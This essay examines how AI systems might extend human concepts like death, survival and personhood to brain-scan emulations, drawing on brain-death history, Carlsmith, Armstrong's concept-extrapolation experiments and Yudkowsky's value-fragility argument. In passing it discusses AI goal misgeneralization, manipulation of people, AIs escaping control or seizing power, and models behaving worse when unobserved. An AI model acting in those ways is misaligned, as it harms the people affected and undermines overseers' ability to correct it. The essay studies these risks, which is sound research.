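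The committee wanted a new criterion because patients in this state were a burden on their families and on hospitals, and because the old criteria could cause controversy when surgeons needed organs for transplants. (Christiaan Barnard had carried out the first human heart transplant the previous December.) These are good reasons to have a clear rule, but they don't show that someone who meets the criterion is dead, and the committee offered little argument for that.

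Lawmakers and doctors then extended the concept in different ways. In 1970, Kansas became the first American state with a law that recognised death by loss of brain function. The law kept a separate definition based on the heart and lungs, and critics complained that this implied two kinds of death. A 1981 model law, which most states adopted in some form, treats a person as dead after the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain". During the 1970s, British doctors settled on the permanent loss of function in the brainstem, which controls breathing and makes consciousness possible. A patient with a destroyed brainstem but some remaining activity higher in the brain could therefore be dead by the British criterion and alive by the American one.

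Japan departed further from the Harvard proposal. Under its 1997 transplant law, loss of brain function counted as death only for people who had agreed in writing to donate their organs and whose families didn't object. Of two patients in the same physical condition, one could be legally dead and the other alive because only one had signed a form. New Jersey's 1991 law lets people reject the brain criterion on religious grounds. In December 2013, doctors in California declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath dead by that criterion. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive until her heart stopped in June 2018. The two states issued death certificates for her about four and a half years apart.

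Medical facts settled part of the question. Doctors could reliably test for the condition, and patients who properly met the criteria didn't recover. Convenience and law settled much of the rest, and most countries now accept some form of brain criterion for death.

People still disagree about why brain death should count as death. The commission behind the 1981 American model law argued that a body without a working brain is no longer an integrated organism. In 1998, the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected about 175 cases in which such a body had survived for at least a week with support, and in one case for more than fourteen years. Bodies in this state can heal wounds, fight infections and sustain a pregnancy. In 2008, the US President's Council on Bioethics conceded that the old argument had failed, but most of its members defended the same criterion with a new argument. An attempt to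 revise the model law stopped in 2023 because the drafters couldn't agree.

Suppose an AI had learned the concept of death from everything written before 1950. It would have known that death ends both a person's heartbeat and their experience, but it would have read of no case in which one ended without the other. It might have guessed that many countries would adopt a brain criterion, but there was no single human answer for it to find, since Britain, Japan and New Jersey went on to give different ones. It could still have ruled out some answers. Many of the Copenhagen polio patients couldn't breathe without help but were awake and could think, and nobody proposed counting them as dead.

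### Three accounts of a right answer

If people later say that a steward extended "death" or "interests" correctly, they could mean one of three things.

They might mean that the steward found a moral fact, one that would be true whatever anyone thought. The best reason to believe in such facts is that whole societies seem to have been wrong. Slaveholders often agreed with one another that a slave's interests counted for little. It is hard to believe that they merely extended the concept of a person differently from us and that neither extension was better.

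If moral facts exist, an AI might find them before we do. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives reasons for optimism: philosophy needs no physical experiments, so it could move quickly, and whatever lets humans know things about philosophy can presumably be copied. But nobody could check the result. An AI that had discovered an unwelcome truth about emulations and an AI with a defective concept of a person would both disagree with us and offer arguments. People would need to know which AI they had before they could trust it on this question, and they couldn't learn that from its record of agreement with us on familiar cases.

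On another account, the right extension is the one we would accept after learning the relevant facts and thinking carefully. This explains how everyone can be wrong now without requiring moral facts independent of us. For example, a family that thinks a diary model is their grandmother would change their minds once they understood how it worked. The account also gives the steward a definite task, which is to predict what we would conclude.

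But reflection may not lead to a single answer. People start with different convictions and may revise them differently. As in Edwin's case, even one person can reach either of two stable views depending on what they encounter first. A steward asked to predict what we would accept on reflection would have to choose whose reflection to simulate and in what order to present the cases, so it would be making part of the decision while appearing only to forecast it. One response is to count only answers that people would reach by nearly every reasonable route. That seems right for the diary models, but it could leave the hardest questions open.

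On the last account, people create the answer by deciding, so nobody can find it in advance. The history of how death is defined supports this. In Japan, a patient's signature became relevant to whether they were dead only because a legislature made it so. According to Shapiro and Roberts, a community can deal with a case its language leaves open by ruling it in or out, using the old word in two senses, or coining new terms, as people did with "biological mother" and "gestational mother".

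One objection is that this account seems to let a society decide anything. If parliaments voted to register diary models as living people, the account would seem to imply that the customers were alive. A defender can answer that decisions only fill gaps in a concept. The concept of survival already excludes a program that makes up its childhood memories, so the vote would change the word's meaning instead of filling a gap. This answer is reasonable, but somebody must judge where the gaps are, and people will disagree about that too.

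The account also limits what a steward can do with good predictions. Even a steward that could forecast the result of a referendum on emulations with 99% accuracy couldn't skip the referendum, just as an accurate opinion poll can't replace an election. On this account, the answer has no authority until people have decided.

### Carlsmith on human-like philosophy

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith takes no firm position on which of these accounts is true, but he argues that AIs will have to extend human concepts regardless. He describes philosophy as a tool for this. Philosophers propose an analysis of a concept, test it on strange cases, and adjust the analysis or their intuitions until the two fit. He compares this to out-of-distribution generalisation in machine learning, with familiar cases as the training data.

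Carlsmith's example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be no single correct way to extend our moral practices to this question. We may still care how an AI extends them, because we want it to do so our way, even if we can't say exactly what our way is. So Carlsmith asks for "human-like" philosophy rather than just good philosophy. Teaching an AI human-like philosophy might resemble bringing someone up in a culture more than teaching them mathematics, where any intelligent species might reach the same results.

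Carlsmith divides the task into capability and disposition. An AI has the capability if it is good at the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and the disposition if it actually uses that kind of philosophy to make decisions. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to have the capability by default, since they would know better than we do how humans would extend a concept. The danger is that they would not act on that knowledge.

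Carlsmith's argument for the first half seems too quick if the islanders are a good model. An AI can know how humans would extend a concept only if there is a particular way they would extend it. Carlsmith accepts that different people might reflect in different ways, and says the task is then relative to whichever people the AI is supposed to follow, as is the rest of alignment. That addresses disagreement between people, but not the case of one group whose answer depends on the order of events.

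The disposition to reason about ethics as humans do could be unusually hard to train. If every intelligent species would reason about engineering safety in much the same way, training on other subjects may produce that kind of reasoning by default, but human ethical reasoning may be too particular to arise this way. Feedback is also harder to get. Developers can check a forecaster's skill on short-term predictions before trusting the long-term ones, but no experiment shows that an ethical judgment was right. Researchers can only observe what people come to agree on, which may be false.

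Carlsmith doesn't think an AI has to copy us exactly, though. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that largely overlaps with honesty, and extends it by "schmilosophy", a slightly inhuman way of reasoning. Such an AI might still be honest in every case that matters, including new ones, just as two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be trustworthy. The match has to be closer in subtle, high-stakes cases, where a small difference in either the concept or the reasoning can change the answer, and it may be impossible to tell which one did.

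He also gives several reasons for thinking that many edge cases matter less than they seem to:

- When it is unclear whether a concept applies, the case often lacks most of what made the concept important. Someone who values life needn't worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive.
- People already get many philosophical questions wrong, from whether a remark was dishonest to much larger political disputes. These mistakes can be costly, but they are only catastrophic if they put us permanently on the wrong path.
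- The most dangerous things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or escaping human control, don't take subtle philosophy to recognise as wrong.
- An AI that is unsure can often ask.

The last three reasons are sound for most of an assistant's work, but the first doesn't fit the scan proposal. A pattern on a grid is a marginal case of life because it has hardly any of the features we care about. A faithful emulation might have nearly all the features we care about in a person, including memories, friendships and fear of death. It is a hard case because features that had always occurred together no longer do, and that doesn't lower the stakes. The patients on ventilators were hard cases of the same kind, and whether they were alive mattered a great deal to their families and to the people waiting for organs.

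Carlsmith himself gives examples where the stakes stay high, mainly manipulation. A very capable AI could predict how people will respond to almost anything it says, far better than a parent can with a child or an advertiser with a customer. Our idea of manipulation wasn't made for such a difference in power. Asking us may not help, because the situation may be too complicated to explain or there may be no time. Worse, the AI may see that people will say yes to one description of the question and no to another, so choosing a description already raises the question of manipulation. Carlsmith also cites policy decisions that later generations can't easily reverse, such as early rules for settling space.

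He recommends waiting on many of these questions. Developers could first build AIs that don't go rogue and can do useful work without a very human-like philosophy, then use them to study the harder problems. How human-like these first AIs' motives must be is a separate question. Developers can't postpone the problem of manipulation, because even the AIs that help with this research would be able to manipulate the people they work with.

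A steward that had to rule on brain scans could face the manipulation problem immediately. "Should we let dying people continue their lives as software?" and "Should we destroy people's brains and run programs that resemble them?" describe the same proposal, but the steward might be able to predict that most people would say yes to the first and no to the second. The results of a public consultation would then reflect the steward's wording as well as people's views.

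### Which questions about software minds have answers

The scan proposal contains several questions, and the three accounts differ more on some of them than on others.

| Question | If there is a moral fact | If it is what we would accept on reflection | If people make it by deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a diary model preserve its customer? | Almost certainly not | No, by nearly every route | No, the existing concept excludes it |
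| Would editing people's wishes so that they are easy to satisfy serve their interests? | There is an answer, probably no | Probably no | Existing judgments cover the crude cases but not the subtle ones |
| Does a signature given before copying bind every copy? | Probably has an answer | Probably not, once the copies' lives differ | Open until lawmakers decide |
| Does a person survive a destructive scan? | May have an answer that nobody knows yet | Possibly different answers for different people | Open until people decide, and societies may differ |
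| How many votes do a thousand copies get? | Fairness may rule out some answers without fixing a number | Depends on what people want elections to do | Open until people decide |

The entries are judgments, and a philosopher could dispute most of them. But the diary models get the same answer in every column, so a steward that approved them would be wrong under all three accounts. A judge could reasonably expect a value certificate to cover that question. Crude cases of editing people's wishes are similar. We already don't think someone is well cared for just because drugs keep them content, and an AI can learn this from familiar cases.

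The accounts differ most over survival. If there is a fact about whether people would survive, billions of them could be about to make a fatal mistake, and waiting for better philosophy could save their lives. If people settle the question by deciding, waiting won't reveal an answer, though they may still want time to argue. People would disagree in either case, so a steward can't use their disagreement to tell which case it is in. Jackman says that our ways of thinking about personal identity developed on the assumption that people don't split, and that no way of applying them to a split seems entirely satisfactory. This is some evidence for a gap in the concept, but a very difficult question with a real answer might look the same to us.

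The steward could still act on some matters without settling how to count copies, and Field's rule for "ave" helps identify them. Suppose that emulations can feel and that a thousand copies of Maria are running. Whether they are one person or a thousand, torturing any of them harms someone, and deleting all of them and every backup ends at least one life. The steward could enforce rules against both immediately. "Deleting one copy kills a person" is true on one reading and false on the other, so a rule about deleting a single copy would require a decision that people haven't made.

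The laws on brain death suggest a compromise on survival. New Jersey lets a patient's religious beliefs determine which criterion doctors apply, and a society could let each adult's own view determine whether a scan counts as their death for purposes such as inheritance and marriage. The compromise would fail if there is a fact about whether people survive a scan and the person being scanned is wrong about it. It also couldn't extend to voting, because someone who chose to count as a thousand voters would be imposing that choice on everyone else in the election.

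## Extending a concept on purpose

Some researchers want AIs to extend human concepts by a deliberate method instead of leaving the result to training. The main advocate is Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and then at the company Aligned AI. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he describes this task as central to AI alignment. He says we want AI to give us a safe and flourishing world, but nobody has defined "safe" or "flourishing" for all the futures an AI could create.

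### Gas, honour and happiness

Armstrong's name for the problem is model splintering, which happens when concepts that worked in one model of the world break down in the model that replaces it. One of his examples comes from physics. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure $P$, volume $V$, amount $n$ and temperature $T$, using a constant $R$ that is the same for every gas:

$$PV = nRT$$

The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it adds two numbers, $a$ and $b$, that differ from one gas to another:

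$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

In the old model, "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" is a single situation, but in the new one it splits into several: a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen, and so on. The split does little harm because the old law is nearly right for each gas in everyday conditions.

Honour is a harder case. Armstrong imagines an ancient Greek AI that Homer has programmed to increase people's honour. The word has covered reputation, a code of conduct, chastity, a right to precedence and vengeance, among other things. People in an honour culture probably felt that it was one definite thing, but its parts have since separated, and Homer's AI would have to choose among them. Armstrong calls this value splintering because the concept that split was part of a goal. His remedy is concept extrapolation, which means deliberately extending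 a concept from the setting where people defined it to a new one.

We might want to tell Homer to use our concepts instead, but Armstrong expects ours to splinter too. Happy people today tend to have friends, good health, some freedom and a continuous sense of who they are. An AI could create beings with only some of these, and Armstrong thinks it would be up to us whether to call them happy. He also thinks some choices would clearly be wrong, such as counting statues of happy people as happy.

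He defines splintering more exactly in terms of a goal, $U$, that scores situations as the old model describes them. Let $q$ translate a familiar situation $s$ from the new model's terms into the old ones. A new version of the goal, $U^*$, fits the past if this holds for every familiar situation:

$$U^*(s) = U(q(s))$$

The goal splinters if several natural versions pass this test but give different results in new situations. Suppose a robot has only ever handled red cubes and blue eggs, and earns a point for each red cube it collects. The new goal could give $\alpha$ points for being red and $1-\alpha$ for being a cube, with any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. For every $\alpha$, a red cube earns 1 point and a blue egg earns 0. But a red egg earns $\alpha$, and nothing in the robot's past determines $\alpha$.

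The definition needs the word "natural" because a goal could also count every red object except one particular cube, much as "grue" fits every green emerald. Armstrong suggests preferring simple versions, but he admits that some of the definition's terms are vague.

Armstrong also noticed that a series of small changes can hide a splinter. Suppose the robot can see only colour when it moves to a factory where colour and shape vary independently. It keeps collecting red objects, even after it gets a better camera, although "collect cubes" would have fitted its original rewards equally well. If it had got the camera before the move, it could have noticed the ambiguity. He concludes that an AI should check each new version of a goal against the cases people originally judged, not only against the previous version. This might help a steward avoid Edwin's mistake with the aeroplane, where an early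 classification settled the matter before he noticed he had a choice.

Some concepts have one obvious successor and others have several. In the interview with AXRP, Armstrong says that "temperature" now has a physical successor, defined by energy and entropy, and a psychological one, which is how hot or cold we feel. In his most hopeful example, a moral one, he sees a fairly direct path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women, although the people who wrote those words didn't intend it. He knows of no theory showing that concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail, so he considers this mainly an experimental question.

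### From lions in deserts to a coin

Imagine a program that learns to sort pictures of lions and huskies. Every lion is in a desert and every husky is in snow, so the program could be learning about animals or about backgrounds. It then receives a picture of a husky in a desert. An ordinary classifier would just label it, usually by whichever feature is easier to detect. A program that used concept extrapolation would go through four steps:

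1. Notice that the picture is new in a way that could affect the answer.
2. List the ways of sorting that fit all the labelled pictures.
3. Find pictures on which those ways disagree.
4. Choose cautiously, or show a person one of the disputed pictures and ask.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) built DivDis, a system that does much of this. They were concerned about cases like X-rays of collapsed lungs. Many of these show the thin drain that doctors insert as treatment, so a classifier may learn to detect the drain and miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

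DivDis trains several classifiers at once. They must all label the known pictures correctly, but their answers on a second, unlabelled set of pictures should be statistically independent. Lee and colleagues chose independence over simple disagreement because a classifier that always gave the opposite answer to another would be using the same feature. A person then labels a few of the pictures on which the classifiers differ most, and the system keeps the most accurate classifier. In tests where a misleading feature matched the labels perfectly, DivDis with 4 labels from the new setting did better than two other methods with 128.

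Aligned AI then created a test called HappyFaces, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. The labelled pictures show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" on them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". In some of the unlabelled pictures, the word doesn't match the face. A program must use both sets to produce one classifier for expressions and another for words. It scores higher if it needs fewer mismatched pictures, which makes sense because a steward may see only a few examples of a new kind of case before it has to act.

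A program can score 0.75 on HappyFaces with mostly random behaviour. Aligned AI's own methods reached 0.925 when 10% of the unlabelled pictures were mismatched, and 0.903 on a combined measure for rates from 0 to 30%. DivDis works best at around 50%, and its design explains why. If a share $m$ of the pictures is mismatched, and each expression and each word appears equally often, the two correct classifiers have this many bits of information in common:

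$$I = 1 + m\log_2 m + (1-m)\log_2(1-m)$$

The shared information is 0 bits when $m$ is 0.5, 0.53 bits when $m$ is 0.1, and 1 bit, the maximum, when $m$ is 1. DivDis penalises shared information, so when $m$ is 0.1 it pushes its classifiers away from the pair that people want. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found the same pattern in experiments. DivDis recovered both features from evenly mixed data, but it missed the correct one when every unlabelled example was mismatched. All the methods in the study had more difficulty as the proportion of mismatches fell further below one half.

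These methods therefore depend on which new cases the program encounters. Armstrong illustrates this with pictures of one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower digit, but hundreds of classifiers would work because any curve in either digit is enough to tell the pictures apart. Later seeing a zero above a one could lead the program to separate upper from lower, while seeing digits with swapped halves could lead it to separate left from right. Similarly, a steward that saw only copied minds might learn to separate the person from the individual copy, but not the body from the memories.

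One commenter argued that HappyFaces amounted to sorting unlabelled pictures into four groups, a well-known problem in machine learning. The test also specifies how many features to look for. Another commenter asked how to stop contestants from cutting each picture into a face and a word. Aligned AI replied that it would ask them not to, because this would use their own knowledge of the features. Nobody has that knowledge about software minds.

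Aligned AI next tried an agent that had to act. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character avoids monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often missed it and ran to the end.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. Their own agent used ACE, Aligned AI's "Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation". It explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without rewards, and produced two possible goals: going right and getting the coin. One version, the "prudent" agent, pursued the average of the two. For another version, a person looked at a picture typical of each goal and chose the correct one. That agent then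 practised in the new kind of level using its own estimate of the reward. They tested the agents on 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple program that only moves and jumps to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

The answer carried just one bit of information, but it clearly affected the agent's behaviour. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. The ACE agent still failed in 28% of levels, and some of its advantage may have come from practising in the new levels, which the standard agent never did. ACE is also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check how it produces its list of goals.

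Developers have a simpler remedy if they know what to vary in training and can vary it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere.

Armstrong reports that ACE has also learned to tell tanks from dark skies, after training on pictures in which every tank appeared on a cloudy day. He adds that a modern image model could probably pass this test because it has seen so many tanks. Passing such a test is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a system can extend a concept to cases it hasn't seen.

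### Three meanings of "survives"

Suppose the steward uses the same procedure on the scan proposal. It lists three possible extensions of "survives": the same body continues, the same psychology continues, or the same legal person continues. These normally agree in familiar cases. The steward considers three policies:

- An open licence allows any adult who agrees to have a destructive scan, and registers the resulting program as the same legal person.
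- A restricted licence does this only for people with a few weeks to live.
- A ban allows no scans.

The scores below are invented, and show how much better or worse each policy is than a ban.

| Policy | Same body | Same psychology | Same legal person | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open licence | −100 | 80 | 60 | 13.3 | −100 |
| Restricted licence | −2 | 20 | 12 | 10 | −2 |
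| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the steward picks the policy with the highest average score, it approves the open licence, even though this kills billions of people if survival requires the same body. If it picks the policy with the best worst case, it bans scans. But the ban looks safe partly because every score is measured relative to it. The steward could instead compare how far each policy might fall short of the best one under the same extension. The open licence could fall short by up to 100 points, the ban by up to 80 and the restricted licence by up to 60, so the restricted licence would be the cautious choice.

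Asking people which concept they choose can score higher than any of these rules. If they choose the body, the steward bans scans and scores 0. If they choose psychology or the legal person, it grants the open licence, which scores 80 for psychology and 60 for the legal person. When the three answers are equally likely, the average is 46.7, which is 33.3 points better than granting the open licence without asking. The steward should therefore ask unless the delay and expense would lower the score by more than 33.3 points.

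This calculation assumes that people have an answer to give. Armstrong says that if they have none, the AI needs another way to resolve the ambiguity and should know that more feedback won't be enough.

The results also depend heavily on which extensions are listed. The last row of the next table adds a fourth, under which a person survives only if their stream of experience is never interrupted. Each policy scores the same under this extension as under "same body".

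| Extensions on the list | Choice by average | Choice by worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Body, psychology, legal person | Open licence (13.3) | Ban (0) |
| Body, psychology | Restricted licence (9) | Ban (0) |
| Psychology, legal person | Open licence (70) | Open licence (60) |
| Body, psychology, legal person, unbroken experience | Restricted licence (7) | Ban (0) |

The average favours the open licence on the original list partly because the licence itself registers the programs as legal persons. Psychology and legal status then both favour the licence, so the average counts one side of the argument twice. Someone could get the result they wanted by splitting one idea into two.

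Leaving out the body is more dangerous. The two remaining extensions both favour the open licence, so the steward approves it even under the worst-case rule. The steward also finds no disagreement between them, so it has no reason to ask anyone.

Making the list as long as possible doesn't solve the problem either. The extension "A person dies if a machine stores a complete record of their brain" fits every past case, because no machine has ever stored one. If the list included it, a worst-case rule would forbid even a complete scan that left the brain unharmed.

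Armstrong has suggested another form of caution: penalising an AI for moving away from the conditions in which people defined its goal. If they defined it using living people with bodies, the AI would try to preserve bodies until someone told it that bodies could change. He admits that this is far too restrictive taken literally, because the AI would even resist moving past the date when its training ended. People would have to say which features may change. For example, they could let a medical AI treat brain activity separately from digestion, although healthy people have both. Most of the problem with the scan proposal is deciding whether to let body and memory separate.

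### What current models may lack

In 2026 Armstrong began looking for people and money for a new programme on what he now calls value generalisation. He argues that current AI models lack strong generalisation, the mix of abilities that lets people pursue a goal in a new situation without losing track of what is going on. People notice that a situation doesn't fit their usual concepts, work out which concepts apply, and then weigh them. He thinks language models are good at the weighing but unreliable at choosing the concepts, and the wrong choice can make a loving relationship sound like slavery.

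Armstrong tested this with a disguised version of an old story, in which Plato defines man as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken in response. He told Claude Fable 5 about a scientist who defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and says this one isn't really human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude defended the victim's humanity, arguing that none of these traits disqualifies anyone. It noticed the similarity to the Plato story and suggested that the listener should have grabbed a plucked bird, but it didn't ask whether he had done so.

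The test is clever, but it is weak evidence because it uses a single prompt. Armstrong also reports no comparison with human readers, many of whom would probably assume that a "fellow" was a person too. He accepts that the prompt was misleading, but says that this is the point, because AIs will face misleading descriptions. A steward would certainly face them. For example, if the consortium's application called its diary models "residents who keep in touch with their families", the steward would need to ask what a resident was.

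One commenter replied that people watching Diogenes could see the chicken, while Claude had only a few words, so the test may measure missing information more than poor generalisation. Armstrong answered that describing a scene correctly is an unsolved problem, which is why self-driving cars still need human oversight. Another commenter argued that language models learn from human writing to generalise much as people do. They would then be as unsure as we would be in situations no society has faced, but they would also pick up our tendency to behave worse when nobody is watching.

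Current systems have solved research problems in mathematics that people had failed to solve for decades, which is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's broader claim that language models can't get very far beyond their training data. His claim about values is more plausible. A computer can check a proof, but no comparable test shows whether an AI has extended "suffering" correctly. An AI can drop a scientific concept that stops being useful, as scientists dropped vitalism, but it can't drop "suffering" if its goal is to prevent suffering. The experiments on trained values also gave mixed results.

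Armstrong says that his programme doesn't depend on current models being poor at generalising. He thinks the work becomes more urgent if they get good at it, because an AI could then know how people would extend a value and still pursue something else. A commenter on the CoinRun result was less worried, arguing that any AI that can do science must notice when two hypotheses fit the evidence and look for a way to test them, so an AI that can't handle an ambiguous goal is probably too weak to be very dangerous. This argument is a good reason to expect capable AIs to notice ambiguity, but they must also want to resolve it as we would.

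*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) proposes a small research team to demonstrate solutions on toy problems and create new benchmarks. The programme has three stages: recognising situations that are new in a way that matters to people's values, selecting the relevant concepts, and extending the values with less and less human help. The first stage would be useful on its own, because an agent that reliably stopped in such situations would be safer than one that carried on. Armstrong calls the early results promising, but the detailed evidence for his approach still comes mostly from pictures and a simple game.

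He also warns that a method for generalising values would probably make AIs more capable overall, so he prefers a company to an academic project because a company could keep dangerous work private. He wants an ethics board to oversee the company, though he doesn't expect to be immune to commercial pressure himself.

### Repeating a small step

*Implications of automated ontology identification* argues that it may be too much to expect a method that can always extend a concept safely, even by a little, because people could repeat the small step until they had answered every question.

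The argument starts with a yes-or-no question and a set of easy cases that people can answer perfectly. The method never says "yes" when the right answer is "no", and it correctly says "yes" to at least one case outside the easy set. If $B_k$ is the set of cases with a "yes" after $k$ rounds, and $N_k$ contains the new ones, then

$$B_{k+1} = B_k \cup N_k$$

Every "yes" in the larger set is still correct, so people can add the new cases to the training examples and run the method again. If the method can find another case whenever one exists, it stops only when none are left.

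The essay gives the example of a paragliding event whose organisers distinguished between licensed and unlicensed pilots. A very experienced pilot then arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could sensibly have classified this pilot in more than one way, and they chose according to their goals. A method that got every such case right would have to take those goals into account, even though its training examples contained only plain facts about licences.

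The essay looked for a proof that no such method can exist but didn't find one, and commenters found several weaknesses in the argument. One pointed out that a method could make progress forever without reaching every answer. For example, a program that recognises Hungarian essays about astrology could keep extending itself to essays with one more blank space at the end and never learn anything more about astrology. The essay's author agreed that the method might have to solve a certain share of the remaining cases in each round.

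Others objected that no real method is always right. If each round independently has a 99% chance of adding no mistakes, the chance of completing 100 rounds without one is about 37%. The author suggested training several systems on different kinds of sensor data and accepting only the cases they all agree on. But another commenter replied that the systems might all make the same mistake.

Commenters also argued that a method can't gain evidence by labelling its own examples. The author agreed, but said this leaves open how much evidence the original examples contain. One commenter suggested removing the paradox by making the method less confident the further it gets from those examples, and the author accepted this. The argument therefore counts only against a method whose confidence doesn't fall with distance.

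Knowing those limits may itself require understanding human values. The author imagines surgery that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. The dog would seem healthy but would starve, because its body could no longer use ordinary food. A mirror-image diamond, though, would be as good as the original. To know that mirroring goes too far for the dog but not the diamond, a system has to know what we want from each. Similarly, a steward would have to know whether moving an emulation to another computer is more like moving a patient to another hospital or like killing the patient and making a replacement.

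A system may not need to find the exact limits, though. One commenter suggests letting it answer "ambiguous" and then choosing plans whose results are clearly good. We can make sure nobody is burning in a volcano without deciding whether every possible arrangement of molecules is a person. A steward could apply this to the scan proposal by postponing destructive scans and supporting research on scans that leave the brain intact, so nobody would have to give up their body. The steward would still have to decide how to count the copies, and if preserving someone's psychology is enough for them to survive, those who died during the delay would have lost their chance to be saved.

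## Deciding what an AI may be trusted to decide

How closely an AI's concept of human interests has to match ours depends on what people let the AI do with it. An AI that sorts complaints for a hospital can misjudge an unusual complaint without doing much harm, but an AI with the power to remake the world according to its concept could destroy whatever the concept leaves out.

### Losing a single value

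In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that leaving just one human value out of a mind could be enough to destroy everything we value. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, our dislike of repetition. It would find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued pleasant feelings, but not the things those feelings are about, would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that valued everything except subjective experience would make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible. He concludes, "a single blow and all value shatters", but adds that not every blow would do this.

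Whether an omission is fatal depends on how the parts of a good life combine. Suppose there are ten goods, and $x_1$ to $x_{10}$ are the shares of the world's resources that go to each. Two simple ways to score the result are

$$V_{\text{sum}} = \sqrt{x_1} + \dots + \sqrt{x_{10}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad V_{\text{product}} = x_1 \times \dots \times x_{10}$$

An AI that ignores one of ten goods and divides everything equally among the other nine still gets 95% of the best possible score if the goods add up, but zero if they multiply. Human values probably combine in both ways. A future without music could still be good, but health and friendship would be worth nothing in a future where nobody experienced them. Even when goods add up, the total can fall sharply if the AI can gain a little of what it values by making the ignored good much worse, for example by saving money on painkillers.

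In the scan proposal, health, freedom and friendship are worth nothing if nobody is having experiences. A steward could weigh these goods exactly as we do and still lose everything by replacing people with diary models that have no experiences.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the argument in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could act that way for many different reasons. They also list ways an AI could misread the goal of "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might digitise everyone's brain to save matter and leave the digital people alone in a simulation, where the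 first to master it would become permanent dictators.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these only as illustrations. They don't expect an AI with every human value but one, because engineers skilled enough to build it could probably also keep it from acting until they had finished. They expect much stranger values. They also say that people needn't list every human desire with the correct weight, and that it matters much more that the AI lets people modify it when they realise they have made a mistake.

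### Filters and targets

Carlsmith accepts much of this argument. He grants that if an AI optimises extremely hard for long-term goals that aren't exactly right, the resulting world will be roughly worthless to us. He also thinks that current methods aren't good enough to build a sovereign AI, which nobody could correct. But he thinks the safe instruction-followers he prefers don't need such accurate concepts.

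He compares recognising an unfamiliar cat with producing the most cat-like picture possible. A program can recognise cats with a slightly inhuman concept of a cat, because nothing is searching for the cases the concept gets wrong. An honest person doesn't look for the most honest action available either, but rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons. A small error in a concept leads to a few wrong classifications when an AI uses the concept as a filter, but if the AI uses it as a target, its search tends to lead it to the errors, as in the earlier example of picking the best of a million options.

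Carlsmith points out that nobody has shown instruction-following to be fragile in the way long-term goals may be. To show this, someone would have to argue that slightly different decision rules that led to the same behaviour in training would probably lead the AI to seize power later. But he admits that filters have weaknesses too. An AI that mustn't lie may find another way to achieve the same harmful result, a problem known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor". A rule with too little weight won't hold when the stakes are high, while too much weight can make an AI too cautious about breaking the rule to be useful.

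His reply makes a good case that an AI with imperfect concepts could still leave people in control. It is less reassuring about unprecedented decisions, because he counts an AI as safe if it rejects opportunities to gain power improperly. A steward that registered diary models as living people would meet this standard, since it would be doing the job people gave it, even though its concept of survival was wrong.

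### Where a steward falls

| Role | How the AI uses its concept | What happens to mistakes | Match needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Applies it to one request at a time | A person usually catches them | Rough |
| Steward making routine decisions | Chooses among a few familiar options | Officials or courts can reverse them | Close on familiar cases |
| Steward making an irreversible decision about a new kind of case | Searches through many possible policies | People may notice them too late | Close on the new cases as well |
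| Sovereign | Shapes the whole future | Nobody can correct them | Exact, or nearly so |

A steward moves between these rows as its work changes. Being able to overrule it protects people only if they notice a mistake while they can still undo it. If the steward permits destructive brain scans and people withdraw that permission a year later, the brains already scanned can't be restored. If the copies made from the scans can vote by then, they may also outnumber everyone who wants to end the scheme. For such decisions, a steward needs a concept of human interests almost as accurate as a sovereign's, even if it obeys every instruction.

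People should therefore decide which decisions to trust an AI with, instead of trusting or distrusting it as a whole. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes deferring to AIs on some tasks while people keep control of others. The paper predicts that refusing to defer will have growing disadvantages as AIs improve, and discusses how AIs could take over most of the work of managing AI risks. Even then, the aim is for humans to stay in charge of long-term decisions that depend heavily on values, such as how to govern the Earth.

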